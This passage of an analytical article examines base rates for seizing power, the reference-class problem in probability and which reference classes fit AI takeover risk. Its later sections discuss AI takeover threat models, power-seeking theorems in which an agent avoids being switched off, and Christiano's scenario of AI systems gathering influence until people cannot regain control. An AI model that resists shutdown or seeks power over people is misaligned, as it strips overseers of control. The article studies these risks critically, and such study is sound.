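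Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's obstacles are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute leads to war is partly a matter of chance. If so, even with perfect knowledge of people's incentives, we could predict roughly how often they fight, but not which of them will.

For most people, the alternative to seizing power is an ordinary life, which they often value highly. For the same reason, few of them try to found a billion-dollar company.

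The Mo Ibrahim Foundation has tried to make leaving office more attractive to African presidents. It offers 5 million dollars, paid over ten years, to leaders who came to power democratically, governed exceptionally well and left on time. In most years no one has won. The prize also requires good government, so the lack of winners doesn't prove that money can't persuade presidents to leave. But a corrupt president can make far more than 5 million dollars by staying, and he may go to prison if he leaves.

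In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett argued from human history that agents with different values usually do better through trade and law than through violence. He wrote that he doesn't share the values of most people on Earth, yet nobody has violently disempowered him. If different values were enough to make conquest worthwhile, there should have been many more attempts.

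Another commenter objected that the drawbacks Barnett had in mind, such as the damage from a war and the risk of losing it, disappear for an agent strong enough to take over easily. Barnett replied that even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile, because the benefits of conquest over compromise might shrink along with the drawbacks. The human record can't settle this disagreement, because almost everyone who might have wanted to disempower Barnett was about as strong as he was and lived under laws against it.

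### Why a winner might hold back

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked why humans with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. He discussed the American nuclear monopoly and contrasted humans with AI systems, which might lack the human reasons for restraint.

One of his reasons is diminishing returns. A second house adds less to most people's lives than the first, and the thousandth adds almost nothing. Someone who is already rich and safe may gain very little from owning the world.

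Aversion to risk is another reason most people do not try to seize power. A government that is doing well is unlikely to accept an even chance of ruling the world if the alternative is destruction. Diminishing returns are one cause of this caution. Suppose a country has a quarter of the world's resources and can take a gamble that would leave it with either all of them or none. If its leaders value resources in proportion to the amount, they should gamble whenever the chance of winning is above 25 percent. If they value resources by the square root of the amount, what they have now is worth half as much to them as the whole world (the square root of a quarter is a half), so they should gamble only if the chance is above 50 percent.

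Bostrom's third reason is internal disagreement. Suppose 100 people share power, and 60 of them could combine to shut out the other 40. After that, 35 of the 60 could shut out the other 25, and then 20 of the 35 could shut out the other 15. Nobody who joins the original plot can be sure of being in the final group. Each of the 100 therefore has a selfish reason to defend the existing rules, even though most would gain from the first step.

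These reasons depend on different circumstances. Risk aversion deters people only when an attempt is risky. Internal disagreement restrains a junta, but not a person who could rule without help. Diminishing returns persist, but they only make success less valuable, so they can't make an attempt worse than not trying unless it has some other drawback.

### If rivals and punishment disappeared

In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon, who tells the story, claims that anyone with such a ring would do much the same, and that people act justly only because they can't get away with injustice.

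If a person has no rivals and faces no punishment, his probability of winning, *p*, is close to 1, and the value of losing hardly matters. He tries to seize power whenever winning is worth more to him than not trying. Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling an agent's options and controlling its motivations. Gyges' ring removes nearly all outside control over his options, so only his motivations can restrain him.

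The four explanations disagree about how much restraint would be left:

| If people hold back now because of | Without rivals or punishment |
|---|---|
| Lack of motive | Most would still not want to rule, but some would take power as a means to other goals |
| Conscience | Most would refuse to murder for power, but many might take it if nobody seemed to get hurt |
| Poor odds | Most would try |
| Better alternatives | It depends on whether the alternatives were better only because fighting was costly |

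People can have more than one reason not to seize power. A general may expect to lose a coup and also be unwilling to kill the president's guards. If the guards leave, his odds improve and he no longer has to kill them, so he may attempt it. Another general may object to the coup itself and would not attempt it even if the guards left. Nobody has measured how many people are held back by poor odds alone, so we can't say how much the rate of attempts would rise if the odds improved.

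Conscience may also give less protection than it seems to, because a person with great power has more ways to take control, and his conscience may allow some of them. If he won't shoot his opponents, he can buy their newspapers or persuade their voters. He may also convince himself that he would rule better than anyone else, in which case his concern for other people becomes a reason to take over.

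In Fearon's model, where peaceful alternatives are better only because fighting is costly, the stronger side never accepts less than *p* − *a*, its chance of winning minus its costs of fighting. As its chance of winning approaches 1 and its costs approach 0, this minimum approaches everything being divided. The two sides may still avoid a war, but only because the weaker one surrenders. Trade would protect the weaker side only if it had something to offer that the stronger side couldn't take by force, such as skilled work that people do badly under threat.

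## The reference-class problem in probability theory

Suppose that generals who hate killing almost never attempt coups, while generals who expect to be arrested often do. A general who hates killing but expects the president to arrest him next week belongs to both groups, and even perfect records for each group wouldn't settle how likely he is to attempt a coup. Doctors and insurers have the same difficulty with patients and customers, even though their data is much better than the data on coups.

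### One man with several survival rates

The English logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. In one of his examples, John Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer, and we want to know whether he will survive the next year. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty survive a year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer.

In ordinary logic, true general statements can't lead to opposite conclusions about Smith. If nobody with his cancer lives five years, he won't either, whatever happens to other residents of India. But the three survival rates can all be true and still suggest different answers.

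The problem is mild when one group lies inside another. We could use the survival rate of all animals, 99 in 100 of which die within a year by Venn's guess, but that group includes mayflies, which have very little in common with Smith. Each extra fact about Smith gives us a group that resembles him more but has fewer members. Venn advised ignoring one fact after another until the group is large enough to give a stable rate. Insurers similarly charged more to people with tuberculosis and sorted trades into ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous, but didn't set a rate for every trade.

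Choosing a reference class is harder when the groups overlap and neither contains the other. Venn imagined that nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. The two rates support opposite conclusions about whether an English person with tuberculosis should go.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem in 1949, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For the Englishman, that would be English people with tuberculosis who have moved to Madeira. If nobody has counted them, Reichenbach thought we should collect the data, because no formula can supply the answer.

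Sometimes the totals for the larger groups settle the probability for an individual. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses a version of a well-known puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid, including nine of the 10 boy scouts and two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The share who failed to pay is 99 percent for the whole crowd, 10 percent for scouts and 33 percent for Canadians, so the puzzle is which figure applies to Alfred. The totals show that he paid, because otherwise the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid would be 11 different people.

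With these numbers, Alfred must have paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so somebody must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If 11 people had paid, the puzzle would remain.

### Which facts should narrow the class

Reichenbach's advice doesn't tell us which facts to use. We could narrow Smith's class to men with his eye colour whose surnames begin with S, but this would throw away data without improving the estimate. In the 1970s, the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that a good reference class is homogeneous, meaning that if we divide it further by any factor, the rate of the event is the same in every part.

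Roth and Tolbert describe an incident at a Washington club that shows why the choice of reference class matters. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were. A white woman gave her coat check to a black member, the historian John Hope Franklin, and told him to fetch her coat. She had used race as her reference class. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin didn't, so the share of attendants among people without uniforms was zero. Dividing those people by race, age or anything else would still give zero in every group.

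Few reference classes are homogeneous. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify homogeneity from a finite amount of data, because it has to hold for every possible way of dividing the class. Even 25 patients can be split into two groups in almost 17 million ways. If three of them died, one of those splits separates the dead from the survivors, and some arbitrary combination of traits, such as birthday and shoe size, will probably match it.

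Salmon's standard may also be too strict. If a patient's heart attack is fully determined in advance, the only homogeneous classes are those in which everybody has one or nobody does. We would then need to know the outcome before choosing the class.

### Narrow classes and small samples

Suppose a surgeon wants to estimate the chance that a patient will die from an operation. The patient is over 65, has diabetes and smokes, and the true risk for such people is 12 percent. In this invented example, the surgeon can choose between four sets of past patients:

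| Reference class | Patients | True death rate | Bias | Typical error from chance | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who had the operation | 10,000 | 4% | 8 points | 0.2 points | 8.0 points |
| Over 65 | 2,000 | 7% | 5 points | 0.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Over 65 with diabetes | 400 | 10% | 2 points | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Over 65 with diabetes, smokers | 25 | 12% | 0 points | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |

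The bias is the gap between the class's true rate and the 12 percent the surgeon wants to know. The error from chance arises because the number of deaths varies from one set of patients to the next. If the true rate is *p* and there are *n* patients, its typical size is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

The total error is the square root of bias² + chance².

The 25 smokers resemble the patient most closely, but the group is too small to give a reliable estimate. We would expect three deaths among them. One death more or less would change the estimate by four percentage points, and there is about a 1 in 25 chance that nobody would have died. The 400 older people with diabetes give a better estimate, even though their true death rate is wrong for this patient.

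But a real surgeon couldn't fill in the bias column. To know that the rate for the 400 is two points too low, she would need to know the true rate for people like her patient, which is what she is trying to find out.

### Other theories of probability have the same problem

So far, probability has meant a share of some group, which is how frequentists define it. Philosophers used to treat the reference-class problem as a weakness of that definition. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that all the other major interpretations of probability have a version of the same problem, unless they avoid it by giving no guidance about what to believe.

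The classical interpretation, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, defines probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. It can be hard to decide which cases are equally possible. Suppose a doctor knows only that a spherical tumour is at most 2 centimetres wide. If every width is equally possible, the chance that it is under 1 centimetre wide is one half. But halving the width of a sphere divides its volume by eight, so if every volume is equally possible, the chance is one eighth. The doctor has to choose between width and volume before she can calculate the probability, just as an insurer has to choose a reference class.

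According to the logical interpretation, probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Rudolf Carnap tried to derive this measure from logic alone. His results depend on which evidence we include and on the language we use to describe it.

Propensity theorists treat probability as a tendency, such as the tendency of a die to land on six. If the tendency belongs to a repeatable set-up, we have to say which set-up John Smith is an instance of. He is a thirty-year-old man with cancer, but he is also in a particular hospital on a hot day, and the set-up could include those details or leave them out. Some propensity theorists avoid this choice by tying his chance of survival to the entire state of the world at that moment. This gives a single probability, but nobody can measure it because the state of the world never repeats.

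Subjectivists take a probability to be a credence, or degree of belief. In the most permissive version, which Bruno de Finetti defended, a person's credences only have to be consistent with each other. This version needs no reference class, but it permits almost any credence. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99 percent sure that the sun will explode tomorrow. He is consistent as long as he gives a 1 percent chance to its not exploding.

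A permissive subjectivist can reply that two people who start with different credences and update them on the same evidence will usually come to agree. This is true when they see many similar cases and neither ruled out the truth at the start. After seeing the same 10,000 operations, two surgeons should have similar views about the death rate. Before the first operation, one could have a credence of 5 percent that the patient will die and the other 80 percent, and neither would need to change it to be consistent.

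Most subjectivists therefore add a rule that credences should match known frequencies. But John Smith belongs to at least three classes with known frequencies, so subjectivists still face the original problem of choosing which class to use.

Devanesan was replying to Jonathan Fuller, who had proposed that doctors treat a patient's risk as a credence. If 3 percent of a population have a heart attack within ten years and that is all a doctor knows about her patient, 3 percent is a sensible credence. But the patient may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete. Treating the risk as a credence doesn't help the doctor combine these facts, because she needs to know how they interact. Two drugs that help separately may help more together, cancel each other out or do harm. If nobody knows which, Devanesan says, there is no rational way to arrive at a number.

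### Probability given what?

Hájek's own proposal was to stop looking for *the* probability that Smith will survive. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the probability of *A* given *B* as

P(*A* | *B*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*B*).

Hájek treats the conditional probability P(*A* | *B*) as basic instead of defining it in terms of unconditional probabilities. There are reasons to do this apart from the reference-class problem. For example, a patient may have a 90 percent chance of recovering given that she has an operation, even if it makes no sense to assign a probability to her choosing to have it. The textbook formula requires that probability because it divides by P(*B*).

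If all probabilities are conditional, Venn's figures no longer conflict. Smith's chance of surviving is 98 percent given that he is a man of thirty, and 20 percent given that he has cancer. Asking for his chance without any condition is a little like asking how fast a passenger on a train is moving without saying whether we mean relative to the carriage or to the track. Likewise, the rates of mass killing among national leaders and among people in general don't conflict, because each is conditional on membership in a different group.

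Hájek thinks his proposal dissolves what he calls the metaphysical problem, which is about what probabilities are. He concedes that it leaves the epistemological problem, which is about what to believe. An insurer has to charge Smith one premium, so she must decide which facts about him to condition on. She can't look up a rate for people who match everything she knows about him, because nobody else does. To get a rate she has to leave out some of the facts, and Hájek's proposal doesn't include a way to choose which ones.

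### Letting the data choose the class

Statisticians have tried to make the choice of reference class less arbitrary. Their methods work well in some cases, but it is less clear that they help with an event that has never happened.

In December 1967 the surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first human-to-human heart transplant, on Louis Washkansky, who was dying of heart failure. By some accounts, Barnard told him that the chance of success was 80 percent. That number had no obvious reference class. Surgeons had transplanted kidneys between people, often successfully, and hearts between dogs. In 1964 a team in Mississippi had given a dying man a chimpanzee's heart, which failed within hours.

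*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) proposes a remedy for the courts. It illustrates the problem with a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Suppose the risk after exposure is 4 in 1,000. If her lawyer compares this with the normal risk for women under fifty with no family history of cancer, which is 1.5 in 1,000, she wins. But she also smokes, and if the defendant uses the normal risk for smokers, 3 in 1,000, she loses.

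Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A model with too many parameters fits accidents in the data and so predicts new cases badly, and a class defined by too many facts does the same. Statisticians already have formulas that weigh fit against complexity. One of the best known is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and *L* is the probability it gives to the observed data. A lower score is better.

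We can try this on the surgeon's patients, assuming the deaths matched the rates in the table exactly. Giving people over 65 their own death rate lowers the score by about 49 points. Separating those with diabetes from the other older patients lowers it by another 4. Separating the 25 smokers raises it by about 2, because the fit improves too little to justify estimating another rate. The criterion therefore picks the 400 older people with diabetes, the class with the smallest total error, and we can apply it without knowing the bias.

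This is better than letting lawyers argue about which class feels natural. But Cheng claims only that his method can show which of two proposed classes is better, which is all a court needs. Nobody knows how to find the best possible class. The econometrician Spanos (2010) objects more generally that using such criteria means choosing from a family of models fixed in advance and assuming that the family is adequate. If the surgeon compares classes based on age, diabetes and smoking when most of the risk depends on who operates, one of those classes will still score best.

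Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied to Cheng that a simpler method would often be enough. In this method, one identifies the facts correlated with the outcome and uses the class of cases that share all of them. Both he and Cheng discuss the case of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian caught smuggling heroin through Kennedy Airport in New York. The court had to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. It used the average for Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport in the same period, and ignored his job as a toll collector because nobody thought toll collectors carried unusual amounts of heroin.

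Both methods need past cases with known outcomes in every class being compared, and human heart transplants had none before Washkansky's. The Akaike criterion would give a misleading answer. With no past cases to fit, a separate death rate for human heart transplants would add to *k* without improving the fit, so using the criterion would always mean grouping them with an older operation, such as kidney transplants, however different the two were.

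### Averaging over several classes

Instead of choosing one class, we could average the rates from several. This works best when a small class lies inside a large one. Statisticians often estimate the rate in the small class as

*w* × (its own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (rate in the larger class), with *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*).

Here *n* is the number of cases in the small class, and *k* is large if small classes of this sort usually have rates close to the larger class's rate. Suppose *k* is 100. The death rate among the 25 smokers then gets a weight of 0.2. If three of them died, the estimate is 10.4 percent, and if none of them died it is 8 percent, which is far more believable than zero.

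Estimating *k* requires data on how much rates vary across many small classes. For a first-of-its-kind operation, *n* is zero, so *w* is zero and the estimate is the rate in the larger class. Someone still has to decide whether that larger class is heart transplants in dogs or kidney transplants.

Averaging the rates for two classes also has little justification when neither class contains the other. Franklin discusses an old puzzle about a Texan philosopher. If 99 percent of Texans are millionaires and 1 percent of philosophers are, the average is 50 percent, but all Texan philosophers might be millionaires, or none might be. Franklin calls the problem of combining such figures unsolved. The true rate may even lie outside the range of the figures we average. If 6 percent of patients on each of two drugs have a stroke, any average is 6 percent, but the rate among patients who take both could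 be 3 percent or 12 percent.

### Many predictions at once

A hospital that predicts which discharged patients will have to come back makes thousands of predictions, and each one depends on which reference class the patient is put in. Roth and Tolbert argue that if the hospital has enough data, two equally good statistical models can't keep disagreeing about thousands of patients, because the hospital can look for mistakes where the models disagree.

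Suppose that for 1,000 patients one model predicts a 30 percent chance of return and the other predicts 10 percent. The hospital treats them as a new reference class and counts how many come back. Whatever the rate is, at least one model will be wrong by 10 points or more. If 14 percent return, the first model was 16 points too high on average and the second was 4 points too low.

The hospital then lowers the first model's predictions for these patients by 16 points, which reduces the model's average squared error on them by 0.16², or about 0.026. The hospital repeats this wherever the two models still differ substantially for a substantial number of people. Every correction lowers a model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop, and by then the models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

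The amount of data required doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how many facts they use about each patient. Roth and Tolbert roughly calculate that it takes about 34,000 cases for two fairly accurate models to agree within 5 points on 95 percent of patients. A large hospital group could collect that many.

The result doesn't establish any one patient's risk. She may be among the 5 percent for whom the models' predictions still differ. If both models put her risk at 12 percent, the hospital knows only that it has found no large group for which that figure is badly off, and she may differ from the others in a way that nobody recorded. Roth and Tolbert say that the problem remains for individuals. They also reject the idea that neural networks avoid it by learning from a huge number of facts at once, since equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same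 person.

The method also assumes that new patients come from the same population as the old ones, but Washkansky was the only member of his population. If one doctor had predicted an 80 percent chance of success and a second had predicted 10 percent, they could have tested their disagreement only by doing more transplants.

Washkansky died of pneumonia after 18 days. Surgeons around the world performed about a hundred more heart transplants in 1968, and most of those patients died within months.

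## Reference classes proposed for AI systems

An AI system with a real chance of taking over the world would be the first of its kind, and people have compared such systems with very different groups.

The reference class is ordinary people in the reassuring argument and people with unchecked power in the alarming one. The economist Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) compares AI systems with hired workers. Carlier and Davidson's reply, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), suggests studying leaders whose own guards killed them. Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have compared AI systems with a new species more capable than ours. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) calculates rates for several classes, including inventions that people thought might wipe out humanity. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will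 artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines what agents with random goals would do.

| Members | Approximate rate | Who proposes or discusses the class | What it shares with AI | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 1 in a billion became a ruler who killed a million civilians | Cegłowski, Pinker | Planning and an understanding of power | The means to seize power |
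| National leaders and dictators | 1 in 220 to 1 in 55 killed a million civilians; about a quarter of presidents tried to outstay a term limit | 80,000 Hours, Carlsmith | The means, if people give AI systems enough control | Goals that came from training |
| Guards and other skilled subordinates | Guards killed about 1 in 10 Roman emperors; nobody has a general rate | Hanson, Carlier and Davidson | Work for someone who can't check all of it | Abilities far beyond their employer's |
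| Species far more capable than their neighbours | Half of large-animal species died out after humans arrived; no other ape is known to have done this | Russell, Ngo | A large gap in ability | Designers who tried to choose their goals |
| Inventions said to threaten extinction | None so far; estimates of 0.6 to 6 percent for the next one | Freitas-Groff | Human makers | Goals of their own |
| All possible agents with goals | Most, if near-absolute power costs them little | Tarsney | Goals and planning | Training by people |

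These rates describe different events, from staying in office too long to wiping out a species, so they don't show which class is most dangerous.

### Ordinary people and powerful people

Many ordinary people don't want power even when they could have it. Levinstein and Rushing (2023) point out in *Robustness and Resource Control* that most people would probably take an easy 10 million dollars, but many would actively avoid becoming president of the United States. This is some evidence that a capable planner need not want to rule. It is most relevant to AI systems with about as much power as an ordinary person, such as a system that answers customers' questions about phone bills.

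National leaders are a better comparison for an AI system that runs an army or a power grid. A system could move into this class without any change in its goals if someone put it in charge of more. But most leaders fought hard for their jobs, and all depend on soldiers and officials who might disobey. An AI system might have great power without having fought for it or depending on people who might disobey.

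### Hired agents and armed guards

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how humanity might gradually lose control. AI systems would pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints to the police, instead of what people want. Some would also seek influence for themselves, until people could no longer regain control. Hanson replied that economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, because employers have always relied on people with goals of their own.

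Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. If the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent may earn an agency rent, a gain beyond the pay he would have accepted. Suppose a steward runs an estate that makes 100 gold coins a year, and he secretly keeps 10. A cleverer steward might make 200 and keep 20, leaving the owner with 180 instead of 90. Hanson finds it plausible that AI systems would follow this pattern, with more capable systems taking more but also leaving more for their owners.

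Hanson notes that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs someone to manage the kingdom would do better with a less capable agent.

Some people who held power on behalf of a child king have taken the throne, while others have given up that power. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, an experienced soldier and administrator whose job was to protect him, took the throne within three months. Louis XV became king of France at five, in 1715. The Duke of Orléans, next in line to the throne, governed for him and handed over power when Louis came of age.

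Carlier and Davidson replied that the economic models leave out the events Christiano feared. Christiano told them that his scenario needs only ordinary agency rents, because the worst harm comes later, when AI systems use what they have accumulated. If a steward saves his coins, buys a gun and shoots the owner, the agency rent includes the coins but not the shooting.

The models also rarely include an agent who is smarter than the principal. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and asked specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they can't show how often principals fail to foresee one.

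Hanson answered that critics can dismiss any theory by pointing to its assumptions, and that anyone who thinks AI is a special case should have to argue for it. This is a good reason not to ignore the economics, but modest rents are still weak evidence about how often agents seize power, because the economic models mostly don't include that action. Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that Hanson's reassurance depends on institutions or rivals that keep agents in check. Carlier and Davidson think people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them, though one reader doubted that people would promptly notice.

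*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same economics to AI systems that work together. It argues that economists already have concepts for agents that hide their goals from the people or systems they work for. These concepts may help designers limit the harm such agents do, but they don't provide a base rate.

Hanson also advised Carlier and Davidson to look for strange situations in the past when thinking about strange futures. Following this advice, they suggested the example of leaders killed by their own guards, which they found closer to many AI scenarios than the usual economic models. In 193, soldiers of the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned off the throne. The sultans of Egypt bought boys as slaves and trained them as elite soldiers called Mamluks. In 1250, a group of Mamluks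 killed the sultan Turanshah, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

Other guards have stayed loyal. When a mutinous army attacked Rome in 1527, most of the pope's Swiss Guards died so that he could escape. The Secret Service has protected American presidents for more than a century without trying to replace one.

Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of guards, but a rough count is possible for Rome. Praetorians killed Caligula, Galba, Pertinax, Elagabalus, Pupienus and Balbinus, about one in ten of the 50 to 60 emperors who reigned while the Guard existed. But the Guard had thousands of members at any time, so only a tiny share of guardsmen ever killed an emperor. A few disloyal guardsmen could put an emperor in serious danger even if all the rest were loyal. A few disloyal AI systems could likewise endanger a government that relied on thousands of them.

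The Praetorians are famous because they killed emperors, so a list that included the palace guards of every kingdom would probably give a much lower rate of killings per ruler.

### A more capable species

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell describes what he calls the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than we are, but their survival now depends on us because we are more intelligent. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their future if they built machines more intelligent than themselves.

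Ngo turned the comparison into what he called the second species argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020):

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future as a result.

The fate of gorillas mainly supports the last step. It shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one, even if the more capable one never set out to rule it. Humans endangered gorillas by hunting them and clearing their forests. The example offers little evidence about the third step, because nobody trained the first humans to look after gorillas.

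Freitas-Groff tried to quantify the comparison using an estimate that half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived. He knew of no other great ape that had driven species to extinction. Averaging the human figure over the eight living species of great ape, including humans, gives 6 percent, and averaging it over about 450 species of primate gives 0.1 percent.

The best figure depends on whether a difference in intelligence is enough, or whether the more intelligent species must also pass some threshold, such as having language. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. This suggests a threshold, in which case humans may be the only relevant species. The 50 percent figure is then based on thousands of years of extinctions but only one species that caused them.

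A species can also lose control without going extinct, as gorillas have. Freitas-Groff's average estimates of the probability of human extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI range from about 0.03 to 4 percent, depending on how he averages. His averages for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control are much higher, at 16 to 26 percent, though these figures aren't probabilities of a takeover.

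### Inventions that people feared

People have worried that earlier inventions, such as nuclear weapons, would destroy humanity, and so far none has. If *n* inventions have threatened extinction and none has caused it, one standard estimate for the next is

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

This gives about 6 percent if we count seven earlier threats and 0.6 percent if we count 81, close to the ends of Freitas-Groff's range. The estimate depends mostly on which threats we count, but also on what we assumed before looking at any inventions. Another common formula, 1 / (*n* + 2), gives 11 percent after seven harmless inventions.

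The class is a natural fit for AI as a technology. It is a poor fit for AI as a power-seeker, because a technology such as a bomb can kill people but doesn't make plans to stop anyone from dismantling it.

### Agents with random goals

If we knew nothing about an AI system's goals, we might treat it as a random member of the class of all possible agents with goals. Several researchers have proved power-seeking theorems, which show that, under certain conditions, most goals favour gaining or keeping power. The best known is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021).

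Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room where it can choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best. So in three cases out of four, the agent should avoid being switched off. If the room offered 99 outcomes, it should do so in 99 cases out of 100.

Tarsney's version makes fewer assumptions about the agent's situation. He measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. Moving to the more powerful position never makes the agent worse off, and for some goals one of the extra lotteries is the best option. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

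In real life, gaining some options usually means giving up others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can then predict what a random agent is likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent must press one of two buttons:

- The red button lets it rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely.
- The blue button lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25 percent and makes the other nine equally likely, at about 8 percent each.

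An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with any other will press the red button, because it is then certain to avoid that outcome. If an agent cares about only one outcome, it will press the blue button, which gives it a 25 percent chance of that outcome instead of 11 percent. We can't say which button gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. No other position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already had very good prospects or stood to lose a lot by seeking it. His result is much less informative about a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

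The power in these theorems also isn't always power over people. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish being well placed to achieve one's own goals from controlling resources that humans depend on. They expect a capable AI system with goals to seek the first but are unsure whether this would lead it to seek the second. They personally estimate a 25 percent chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

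Thorstad objects to the way the theorems count options. He imagines adding Dreamland, a place where an agent can do many harmless things, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If the small example is changed so that an agent that lets people switch it off goes to a Dreamland with 100 harmless outcomes, while the room still has three, the same counting implies that the agent should go to Dreamland 97 percent of the time. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat all the harmless outcomes as much the same, we can no longer infer that it will resist being switched off just because that leads to only one outcome. The probability depends on what we count as equally likely, as it did for the doctor who had to choose between the width and the volume of a tumour.

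Thorstad also denies that the number of bad options is much evidence of how an agent will behave. There are many ways to harm an old lady who wants to cross the road and few ways to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to rob her. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he says that we want to know what AI systems will do after people have chosen how to design them. A theorem about random goals doesn't account for those choices.

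Tarsney accepts that he hasn't shown real AI systems will have anything like random goals. The class might still be useful to people who think training gives developers almost no control over a system's goals, but those who think training usually works will have little reason to use it.

### Whether AI has a usable reference class

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these comparisons can support a probability estimate that governments should act on. Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and using a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20 percent. But human extinction caused by AI is unlike any past event. Narayanan and Kapoor think animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent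 AI or lose control of it.

Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, even though nobody has recorded one, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to estimate the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38 percent.

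A good forecasting record doesn't settle which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 percent. The second greatly exaggerates the risk of very rare disasters, but under one common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million predictions to show reliably that the first is better.

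One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They had already answered this objection by arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a political view, which someone could reject while accepting everything they say about probability.

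A missing reference class is also not a reason to think that a risk is small. Russell asks what we would do if an advanced alien civilisation sent a message saying that it would arrive in a few decades. We would have no past arrivals to count, but it would be foolish to ignore the message. (The difficult question with AI is how closely the evidence resembles such a message.)

Defenders of forecasting add that people have to act on some view of the risk anyway. Stating numbers makes it easier to see when one person who calls a disaster "unlikely" means 1 percent and another means 1 in a million. This is a good reason to state numbers, though it doesn't make them accurate.

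### What people mean by the outside view

Forecasters often recommend starting with the outside view, an estimate based on similar cases, before looking at the details. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked on a school textbook with a team that expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished the book in eight years.

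Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, complained in a 2021 essay that people had begun to use "outside view" for many things besides predicting from similar cases, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several opinions and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Research that supports using similar cases doesn't show that all of these methods work. He proposed that people drop the term and name the method they are using.

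His advice would help in arguments about AI takeover, because a person who calls takeover unlikely "on the outside view" may mean that ordinary people rarely seize power, that earlier predictions of doom were wrong, or that most experts disagree. Each claim needs different evidence. Kahneman's colleague had records of teams doing nearly the same job, but the closest cases to an AI takeover, such as Roman guards overthrowing emperors or mammoths going extinct, are much less similar to it.

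### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

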